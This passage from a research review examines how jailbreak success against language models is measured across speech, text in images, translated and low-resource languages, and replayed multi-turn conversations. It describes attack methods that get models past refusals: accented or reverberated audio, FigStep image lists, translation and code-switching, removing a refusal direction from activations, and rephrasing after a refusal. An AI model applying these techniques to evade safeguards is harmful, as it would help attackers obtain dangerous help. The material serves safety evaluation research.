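Neither ARMS nor OpenRT tests speech, where a request can also vary in accent, pace and background noise. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), open audio models answered harmful spoken questions 69% of the time on average. That figure alone doesn't show that speech bypassed their safeguards, since a model with weak safety training might also answer the same questions when typed.

*Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2025) added echo, reverberation and whispering to spoken requests in several languages and accents. The largest increase in success rate among the many combinations was 57 percentage points, for reverberated speech in a Kenyan accent on a model called MERaLiON, so a typical accent or echo would have a smaller effect. In the multilingual tests, spoken attacks succeeded about three times as often as text-only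 ones, which is more useful for judging whether speech makes a difference. Hughes and colleagues also found that Best-of-N worked on recordings and pictures.

An unfamiliar accent or a noisy room can raise or lower the success rate of a spoken jailbreak. The request may sound unlike anything in safety training, so the model answers when it should refuse. The model may also mishear the request and give a harmless reply. A low success rate in noisy audio could mean that the model refused or that it didn't understand the request.

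Testers often measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of words that a transcript changes, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. This can understate the problem. If a model mishears a request as "How do I fold a paper coat?", only one word in seven is wrong, an error rate of 14%, but the forbidden request is gone. It is better to check whether the model can identify what the speaker wanted. If a system transcribes speech before answering, the tester can also send the transcript as typed text. If the system refuses the correct wording but not the transcript, that would suggest the transcriber is the cause.

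### Telling safety from a failure to read

Pictures raise the same problem. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to two models, first as typed text and then as writing in a picture. Both models answer 10 of the typed requests, or 5%. These are invented results for the pictures:

| | Pictures read correctly | Harmful answers | ASR | Harmful answers among pictures read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
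| Model A | 190 | 38 | 19% | 20% |
| Model B | 80 | 32 | 16% | 40% |

Model B looks slightly safer, but when it can read a request it is twice as likely to comply. If $r$ is the share of pictures that a model reads and $c$ is the share of those that it answers harmfully, then

$$\text{ASR} = r \times c,$$

assuming that a request the model can't read never succeeds. For model B, this is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. If an update let it read 95% of the pictures and left its refusals unchanged, its attack success rate would rise to 38%. The developer would appear to have made the model less safe by improving its eyesight.

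Testers need to check how well a model reads text in images by using harmless sentences with the same length, typeface and layout as the harmful requests. If they asked the model to copy out a harmful sentence, it might read the sentence perfectly but refuse to copy it, and the testers would mistake the refusal for a reading failure. The harmless sentences show how well the model reads that kind of image, but not whether it read a particular harmful request. The estimate is also approximate because harmful requests may contain rarer words.

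FigStep rewrites the request as a list and puts that list in a picture, so the right comparison is the same list in typed form. If the model completes both versions, the list was enough to get past the refusal without the picture. When a request is split between a photograph and a question, the tester can replace the photograph with a typed description.

A third control is to send the typed request with a blank or harmless picture, because any picture might change how a model responds. When an attack optimizes a picture's pixels, the best comparison is the same picture before optimization, which Schaeffer and colleagues used.

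Results from Cui and colleagues show why these controls are necessary. Their attack added a picture and extra wording to each request, and on open models they also tested the wording alone. With one set of requests, LLaVA 1.6 gave harmful answers 80% of the time with no attack, 92% with the wording alone and 88% with both, so adding the picture did not make the attack more successful. On GLM-4.1V, the wording alone reduced the rate from 46% to 8%, but adding the picture raised it to 66%. The paper reports no such comparison for the three commercial models, where the rise from 20% to 32% could come from the picture, the wording or both.

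## Does translating a request change whether a model refuses it?

Testing a model in another language means translating the request and often the reply. To test the paper-boat chatbot in Zulu, a tester translates "How do I fold a paper boat?" and sends the translation to the model. Then either a Zulu speaker judges the reply or the tester translates it into English for the usual judge. The tester also sends the original English question to the same model as a baseline.

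A poor translation can change the request before the model sees it. Testers can check for this by translating the request back into English and comparing it with the original. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, did this for requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They kept only requests that scored at least one standard deviation above average on three measures of similarity, which left 47 of the 314 requests in MultiJail, a public test set. This filter gives cleaner translations, but 47 requests are too few to measure small differences.

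### The early results and newer models

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong and colleagues, 2023) translated AdvBench requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4 in 12 languages. The attack success rate rose from under 1% in English to 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% counts an attack as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages, so the rate for a single language was lower.

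*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail. When requests were translated but otherwise unchanged, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 10.19% of the time on average, compared with less than 1% in English. The rates are much higher if an attacker can try every language and needs only one to work. Such an attacker would have succeeded on 44.76% of requests to ChatGPT and 27.30% to GPT-4. With only high-resource languages, those rates were 10.79% and 5.71%.

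Translation alone is much less likely to get harmful answers from many newer models. Marx and Dunaiski sent their 47 requests to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and only DeepSeek V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). They contrast this with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, but that figure must come from the experiment in which Deng and colleagues also added a jailbreak instruction to each request. With translation alone, an attacker who could choose from every language succeeded 44.76% of the time, so the rate for Kiswahili can't have been higher than that. Refusals have probably improved since 2023, but by less than this comparison suggests.

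Smaller models still show some gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 (9.3%) when the same requests were translated into five other languages. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores of 1.00, both in English and on average across four languages including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and averaged 0.53 across all four, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human labels, also found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

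Translation can also make a model more cautious. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate English prompts into Korean and tested 14 models. The original prompts contained jailbreaks that red-teamers had refined against American models, and harm scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean. When the researchers removed the jailbreaks and sent short, plain requests, five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

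Part of the original drop probably came from the jailbreaks losing their effect in translation. Some models also refused harmless requests in Korean up to twice as often as in English, so a lower harm score doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at recognizing harm. Lee and colleagues cite a statistical analysis in which some models were weaker in English than in low-resource languages.

### Global Security Blind Spots

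The widest recent test, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), compared English with 78 low-resource languages on ten widely used models. Among requests that a model had answered safely in English, mean bypass rates after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

These are conditional rates. The bypass rate is

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{requests safe in English and unsafe in translation}}{\text{requests safe in English}}.$$

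Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 requests safely in English, but answers 270 of those 900 unsafely in translation. The bypass rate is 270/900, or 30%. If the model also answers 80 of the other 100 requests unsafely in translation, the raw unsafe rate is 350/1,000, or 35%. The raw rate includes 80 failures that don't depend on translation, since the model also failed on those requests in English.

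Counting only the requests that a model answered safely in English doesn't remove the effect of chance. Suppose that a model gives an unsafe answer to any request 30% of the time, whatever the language. Of 1,000 requests, it would answer about 700 safely in English, and about 210 of those would get unsafe answers when translated. The bypass rate would be 30% even though translation had no effect. Chance alone should produce a bypass rate no higher than the raw unsafe rate in English, so in the first example it could account for at most 10 of the 30 percentage points. A tester can measure the effect of chance by resending, in English, the 900 requests that were answered safely.

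Migone also found that the bypass rates don't rank the models consistently. Nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of conditioning on English safety, although all three used the same responses and estimated the same quantity. In a hypothetical example of how this can happen, model A answers 900 requests safely in English, and model B answers only 600 safely, all of them among A's 900.

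| Requests counted | Model A: unsafe in translation | Model B: unsafe in translation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Those each model answered safely in English | 270 of 900 (30%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Those both answered safely in English | 120 of 600 (20%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

B looks better in the first row because that row leaves out 300 harder requests that B had already failed on in English. A refused those requests in English and then failed on half of them in translation. On the 600 requests that both models refused in English, A does better in translation. Both rows are valid. The first measures how much of its own safety each model loses in translation, and the second compares the models on the same requests.

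Migone found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, and most of the models shared this pattern. The pattern is hard to separate from translation quality, because translations into those languages also tended to break down. The differences between models were significant and remained after every control Migone applied. Bad translations would tend to affect all the models, so they explain the shared pattern better than the differences. They could still contribute to the differences if some models handle garbled text better than others.

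Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier stage of the same study. The requests came from public sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples. An automatic grader marked about 210,000 responses as safe or unsafe, or roughly 266 per model in each language. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. For example, if the unsafe rate in an Indo-European language were 30%, the rate in the other families would be between 41% and 45%.

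Welo Data attributed this pattern to differences in how much data exists in each language, but Migone's later caution about translation makes that explanation less certain. A company press release (2026) names Migone as Welo Data's vice president of research and innovation. The company sells multilingual training data, so it benefits if buyers believe the gap is large. The broad coverage is still valuable, and the finding that the rankings are unstable doesn't help the company sell data. But without native speakers judging the answers in each language, the 21.9% to 44.4% range is weak evidence of how often translation gives an attacker usable help.

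### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

A smaller study, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), did use native speakers. The team wrote or adapted 400 harmful requests in English, 100 each on abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes. More than half were new and described situations specific to Nigeria. A Yoruba linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that takes much of its vocabulary from English.

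The researchers sent each of the 1,200 requests once to each of six models. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each of 2,160 sampled responses was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request. A third person settled disagreements. Agreement between the two native speakers was at least 0.64 on every question, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

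| Model | ASR: English | ASR: Yoruba | ASR: Pidgin | Understood: English | Understood: Yoruba | Understood: Pidgin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
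| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

GPT-4o mini had the largest increase in attack success rate in Yoruba, from 18% in English to 41%, while its refusal rate fell from 47% to 1%. Each rate comes from about 120 responses. The 95% Wilson intervals for attack success are roughly 12% to 26% in English and 33% to 50% in Yoruba, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the increase.

The lower attack success rates are harder to interpret, because a model may not have understood the request. Qwen3 32B refused 1% of requests in Yoruba but understood only 8%, so its 1% attack success rate is little evidence that it is safe. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, had an attack success rate of 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba, but it also understood fewer of the Yoruba requests. Dividing the attack success rate by the share of requests understood, as with pictures, gives 88% in English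 and 89% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and refused 55%.

The understanding scores are rough. Annotators marked GPT-4o mini as understanding half the English requests and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is implausible. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the annotators may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. But they marked Gemini as understanding 98% of the English requests even though it refused 69%, so they may not have treated refusals consistently. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba requests but was marked as understanding only 8%, so some of its harmful answers were to requests it was marked as not understanding.

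*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba. The researchers translated its answers into English and used an automatic classifier to judge them. Anyanwu and colleagues' annotators also found that the same model almost never refused in Yoruba, but they judged only 11% of its responses harmful. The two studies used different requests, but much of the gap probably comes from confused responses that the classifier counted as compliance. Keyword matching led to the same mistake in Nguyen and colleagues' test of translated requests.

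All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *TukaBench* (2026), another benchmark for African languages, reports that GPT-5.2 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer off-topic ones than GPT-4o in every language tested.

### Mixed languages, other scripts and local details

Many people mix languages within a sentence (code-switching) or write one language in another's script (transliteration), such as Hindi in Latin letters. *Minionese*, a benchmark covering 18 languages, compares both with ordinary translation. Code-switching remained effective as an attack even with the lowest-resource languages, perhaps because the parts in a familiar language help the model understand the request. The effect of transliteration depended on the script.

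Anyanwu and colleagues cite an earlier test of ten models in which code-switching raised attack success by nearly 47% compared with English alone. To learn why, a tester has to know which part of the prompt is in which language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes a test that puts the request in Spanish and the rest of the prompt in English, or the reverse. The paper recommends matching the requests and recording how much text is in each language.

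There is less evidence on dialects. Nigerian Pidgin is a separate language, but it is close enough to English to be a useful comparison. Three of the six models had attack success rates 12 to 15 points higher in Pidgin than in English, so a model's refusals can weaken even in a language that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

Researchers disagree about whether adding local details to a translated request makes it more likely to draw a harmful response. *TukaBench* found more failures when requests reflected local culture than when they were direct translations. But when Lee and colleagues replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, harm scores fell by about 4 points on average. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared four leading open models in eight languages. Local details raised attack success on Apertus-8B in every language, but lowered it on the other three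 models in most languages. Results may also depend on how the requests are written. Lee and colleagues kept the original scenario and changed only the names and details. A request written from scratch about a local conflict may describe a harm that safety training never covered.

### Why refusals might weaken

The Pidgin results fit Wei and colleagues' idea of narrow coverage, which predicts that refusals are weakest in languages that a model understands but that were rare in its safety training. Attacks on Qwen3 32B succeeded 13% of the time in English, 28% in Pidgin and 1% in Yoruba, and the model understood most of the Pidgin but almost none of the Yoruba. The success rate for Llama 3.1 8B also rose from English to Pidgin and fell in Yoruba. GPT-4o mini had its highest attack success rate in Yoruba, but it understood Yoruba much better than most of the other models did.

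Weak understanding of a language can therefore hide a gap in safety training, but it can also prevent a refusal when the model doesn't recognize that a request is harmful. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in low-resource languages, but also that it followed the request only about 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource languages. The paper also reports that training a model on safety data translated into several languages was difficult to make work for low-resource ones. This suggests that adding safety examples isn't enough when a model has seen little of the language in general training.

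The Korean results only partly support the idea that more training in a language produces stronger refusals. Two of the four models built by Korean developers complied with plain requests less often in Korean than in English, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, but the other two showed almost no difference. A proper test would compare models that differ only in how much general or safety training they had in each language, but developers rarely publish that information.

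Another possibility is that the mechanism behind refusals works in many languages, but some languages don't trigger it reliably. To look for such a mechanism, researchers record a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads, for harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction $d$. If $\hat{d}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation $x$ by computing

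$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{d})\hat{d}.$$

If the model then stops refusing, the direction must play a part in producing refusals.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* used this method in 14 languages. Removing the direction found in English stopped almost all refusals in the other languages too, so the models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism across languages. But the activations for harmful and harmless requests were often closer together in other languages than in English. A harmful request in one of those languages may therefore produce too weak a signal to trigger a refusal.

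This is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but most of the languages have plenty of training text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that the severe failure in Yoruba could be typical of low-resource languages or specific to Yoruba. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to a later step in the process, because models represent a request as harmful but don't refuse it.

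Lee and colleagues saw signs of both problems in models' written reasoning. Among cases where a model was less safe in Korean than in English, the model showed no awareness of the jailbreak in 48.2%. In another 20.5%, it identified the jailbreak in its reasoning but gave no sign of this in its answer. The written reasoning may not be what caused the answers, and these results come from Korean, which has far more training text than Yoruba.

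## How much of the language gap is measurement error?

When a tester sends the paper-boat question in Zulu, an error in translating the request, or in translating or judging the answer, can change the attack success rate even if the model is as willing to help in Zulu as in English.

### From the translated request to the verdict

A bad translation can make the measured attack success rate too low or too high. Suppose the Zulu version of a request asks how to float a paper boat rather than how to fold one, and the model answers. A judge that compares the answer with the base request should record a failed attack, which makes the rate too low, but one that mainly checks for a helpful answer may record a success, which makes it too high. The second error may have happened in MultiJail, where the Bengali version of a request about hot-wiring a car asks about warming one up. *Why Do Safety Guardrails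 Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 43% of responses to the Bengali version counted as safe, far fewer than expected from the English version.

A garbled request usually lowers the attack success rate because it obscures what the attacker wants. When Marx and Dunaiski ran longer conversations through Google Translate, isiXhosa and isiZulu had the lowest success rates and more irrelevant or nonsensical answers. Native speakers who corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves raised the isiZulu rate from 49% to 62%, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to better translations. But human testers also raised the English rate from 73% to 88%, with no translation to correct, so the gain may come from having a person adapt to the replies.

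Discarding doubtful translations gives a better estimate of how much they affect the results. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, keeping only the requests on which two translators roughly agreed changed each language's unsafe rate by at most 2.4 points. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) measured whether a model would fetch a web page named in a harmful request, which can be scored without a judge. On average, ten models fetched the page 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% of the time in six other languages. The rate in Igbo was 27.5 points higher than in English, and still 23.3 points higher with only the translations that passed the strictest check. Four commercial models fetched pages for harmless requests about 95% of the time in both languages, so a general increase in tool use doesn't explain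 the rise. Fetching a page is only a step towards harmful help, but this is good evidence that part of the language gap is real.

When a model gives useless answers, the measured success rate understates its willingness to comply. *TukaBench* labels responses "deflected" if they neither refuse nor do what the user asked. The average refusal rate fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six African languages, but the success rate rose by only 1.4 points. Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, which accounts for most of the drop in refusals. A more capable model might give harmful answers instead of deflecting. On locally written Amharic requests, Grok 4.3 deflected less often than Grok 3 (27% versus 50%) and had a higher success rate (18% versus 13%).

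An answer can also be on topic and still be poor. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) rated the harmfulness of responses to jailbreak prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B's responses that weren't refusals averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages. Part of the difference may come from a limit of 768 tokens per answer, which cut off more of the non-English answers because their scripts need more tokens.

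Translating the answer back into English can add more errors. A translator may turn broken text into clear English, making the answer look more useful than it was, or may lose the detail that made it harmful. For the lower-resource languages in Nawal and colleagues' study, a judge gave the original answer and its English translation the same label 72.4% to 94.7% of the time. In Igbo and Swahili, where the researchers also used a second translation service, the labels on the original and both translations all matched 60.3% to 85.5% of the time. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) left answers untranslated because its judge was more accurate that way in early tests.

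### How often judges agree with native speakers

*TukaBench* reports the largest recent check on African languages. Three native speakers of each language labelled 250 responses as harmful, refused or deflected, and the majority label was final. The table shows how often three AI judges chose that label.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
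| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 74% | 68% | 69% | 67% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 judged the responses for the benchmark's published results, and its accuracy also depended on which model it was judging. In Igbo, it agreed with people on 72% of GPT-5.2's responses but only 45% of GPT-4o's, so a comparison of those two models in Igbo fails Chouldechova and colleagues' condition of equal judge errors. No human labelled the English responses, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the disagreement comes from the language and how much from the three labels being hard to apply.

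Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker per language score 400 responses. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 on safe-or-unsafe labels in Hindi and Bengali, and 0.81 in Marathi, so judges can do fairly well outside English.

An automated judge can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of training text. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the government test that found slightly weaker safeguards outside English, reports that the judge and human labels differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers as safe, which makes the attack success rate too low.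 The judge also missed Farsi refusals that didn't come at the start, and Farsi answers often explained the problem before declining. If a test counts every non-refusal as a successful attack, this error makes the rate too high.

Safety classifiers have the same problem. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard matched human labels on all 50 Korean responses but only 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma Guard matched 88% of the Korean labels and 64% of the Swahili. But the human labelers read the Swahili responses in Korean translation, so some of the apparent errors may come from the translation.

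These agreement figures limit how wrong a success rate can be, but they don't show whether it is too high or too low. If a judge and a native speaker disagree in 10% of cases about whether a response is harmful, the judge's rate could be off by up to 10 points in either direction, or exactly right if the mistakes cancel out. Many reported language gaps are smaller than 10 points, including the differences of 4.5 and 6.0 points that Lee and colleagues found between English and Korean.

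### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A student may get an exam question wrong because the student is weak or because the question is hard. Item response theory gives each student an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and estimates both from the full table of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

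$$\sigma(\theta-\beta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

Here the models are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe response is a right answer. For model $j$, request $i$ and language $L$,

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big).$$

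- $\theta_j$ is the model's general robustness.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language.

The formula's remaining two parameters are $\delta_{jL}$, which measures how much stronger or weaker a model is in one language than its general robustness suggests, and $\alpha_i$, which measures how sharply a request distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In English, $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are zero.

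Suppose $\theta=3$, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0$. The model then responds safely in English 88% of the time. A language difficulty of 0.5 lowers this to 82% for every equally difficult request. If one request also has a $\tau$ of 2, its rate falls to 38%, and a tester should check that request's translation.

A fall in safety across a whole language could come from a high $\gamma$ or from a high $\tau$ on every request. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of $\tau$ are small. An error that affects a whole language, such as a judge that is too strict in Javanese, would therefore mostly appear as language difficulty, and the method couldn't distinguish it from a real weakness.

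### Results from 1.9 million responses

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on MultiJail's 315 requests in English and nine other languages. They ran most of the models at four settings for how randomly they choose words, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged the roughly 1.9 million responses.

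English had the highest unsafe rate of any language in 22 of the 61 configurations, contrary to the usual expectation that models are least safe in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. With one setting per model, English had the highest rate in 6 of 16 models. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

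Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it understood less. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for responses that showed a failure to understand the language, and it found them in 2.2% of the cases checked. Correcting for these changed the unsafe rates by less than one point. This check would have missed fluent but useless answers. But the researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the low-resource language, which is better evidence that the difference is real. Bad translation alone can't explain the difference, because the same translations produced the opposite pattern in many GPT configurations.

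Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. However, six of the 50 most extreme values came from severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a request about drugging someone's drink had become a question about secretly drinking it. Bad translations therefore explain little of the average gap but some of the most extreme cases, which matters to anyone who uses a list of the worst failures to decide what to fix.

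A correct translation can still change how threatening a request seems. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of $\tau$ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers. Three AI judges were also less reliable on extreme cases. They disagreed about whether a response was safe for 17.7% of the 100 largest gaps in either direction, compared with 9.8% of the rest.

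Zhang and colleagues tested the method by hiding some of the results and predicting them from the others. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response gets a higher predicted chance of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Hidden results | Full method | Method without $\tau$ | Request's average in that language | Model's average |
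|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A random 20% | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| One developer's models | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

The full method did best at filling random gaps in the data. It also predicted results in an unseen language well, though $\tau$ added nothing there, because nobody can estimate a request's special difficulty in a language without data from that language. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the method with a request's average across the other languages, a simple alternative that might also have done well. For an unseen developer, looking up how other models had handled the same request in the same language worked better than the full method.

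All these predictions are of the judge's labels, so if GPT-5.2 made the same mistake every time in Bengali, the method could learn to predict that mistake. In a check of 30 responses per language, GPT-5.2's average agreement with two of the researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.96 in English and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese. It was 1.00 in Swahili, but that check relied on Google Translate.

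### Translated requests and local harms

Even a perfectly translated request may be scored wrongly if it is acceptable in one place but not in another. One request in Vij and colleagues' exercise involved the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese test judged answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the poem's copyright had already expired. Helping would therefore have been acceptable, but a tester who kept the original label would have counted it as a failure.

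The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) warns that translated English tests may miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Forum is an industry body founded by AI developers, and its brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. It recommends tests that native speakers write from scratch, and separate checks of AI judges in each language and cultural setting. Local conditions can change how dangerous an answer is, so instructions that pose little risk where the law restricts access to biological materials may give real help where it doesn't. The brief reports no new experiments, and some of its evidence comes from Vij and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues.

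*TukaBench* makes it possible to compare the two approaches. One set contains direct translations of 100 English requests. For another, native speakers first gave those requests African settings. The third has 343 new requests about matters such as local government and regional conflicts. People in Nigeria wrote these in English, and native speakers of seven African languages translated them and adapted the details. These are attack success rates, with the African figures averaged over the seven languages:

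| Requests | GPT-4o: English | GPT-4o: African | GPT-5.2: English | GPT-5.2: African | Claude Opus 4.8: English | Claude Opus 4.8: African |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct translations | 3% | 15% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Given African settings | 23% | 28% | 7% | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Written about local harms | 24% | 26% | 9% | 13% | 20% | 12% |

*TukaBench* concludes that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk in real use. But the requests with local details also succeeded more often in English. For GPT-4o, the gap between English and the African languages shrank from 12 points to 2, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it reversed. Most of the increase in success therefore comes from what the requests ask or how they ask it. The 343 new requests were also harder by design, because the researchers had removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The judge disagreed with native speakers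 often enough that gaps of a few points in this table could be measurement error.

A translated set is better for measuring the effect of language, provided that native speakers check that each request keeps its meaning, but it can't reveal harms that its English authors never considered. A locally written set can, and it can also estimate how often a model fails on them if the requests are a fair sample of what local people might ask. But its success rate can't be compared directly with the rate on a different English set. *TukaBench* avoids this problem by also keeping an English version of each local request. Requests written directly in the local language, like those in the Aya Red-teaming dataset that *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes, avoid English phrasing, but a tester would have to translate them carefully into English before using them to measure a language gap.

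## Can a recorded attack stand in for a live attacker?

Most of the tests in other languages sent each request as a single message. An attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase, argue or change the subject, and several messages together may get an answer that none of them would have produced alone. Testing with a live attacker is slow, and every model gets a different test. A faster method is to save the messages from one conversation and send them to other models.

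### Three ways to test one conversation

Suppose a tester has a record of a four-turn conversation with the paper-boat chatbot. The user first asked about the history of paper folding and then about paper toys, and the chatbot answered both times. In the third turn, the user asked how to fold a boat, and the chatbot refused. In the fourth, the user said the boat was for a school play and asked again, and the chatbot gave the folding instructions.

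In query replay, the tester sends the four user messages, one at a time, to a new target model, which writes its own replies. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of how models handle simulated scams, uses this method, so every model receives the same messages from the scammer and only the model's own earlier replies differ. But the recorded messages may stop making sense in the new conversation. If the new model's third reply already explains the folds, the fourth message is a request for something the user already has. If the reply includes a question about what size of boat the user wants, the recorded messages won't contain an answer.

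In prefix replay, the tester gives the new model the record through the fourth user message, including the first chatbot's three replies, and asks only for the next reply. *One Battle After Another* (2025) points out that such tests allow a controlled comparison but miss how a model's own replies would have shaped the conversation. The new model might have changed the subject at the second turn, for example, but replay doesn't let it. The model may also recognize that it didn't write the earlier replies.

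A live attacker has the same goal but writes each message after reading the target's last reply. If the target becomes suspicious at the second turn, the attacker can return to discussing history for a while before asking about boats.

| | User messages | Earlier replies | New text needed for four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query replay | Recorded | Written by the target | Four replies |
| Prefix replay | Recorded | Recorded | One reply |
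| Live attack | Written during the test | Written by the target | Four replies and up to four attacker messages |

Only prefix replay and query replay repeat the same inputs across models. Prefix replay repeats everything the model reads, while query replay repeats only the user's messages. A live attacker writes different messages to each model, so a difference between two models' attack success rates may partly reflect differences in the quality of those messages.

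### Frozen, reworded and live attacks on a medical chatbot

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, compared query replay with a live attacker on the same requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. They took 466 medical requests a patient might make, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, and extended each into a four-turn conversation.

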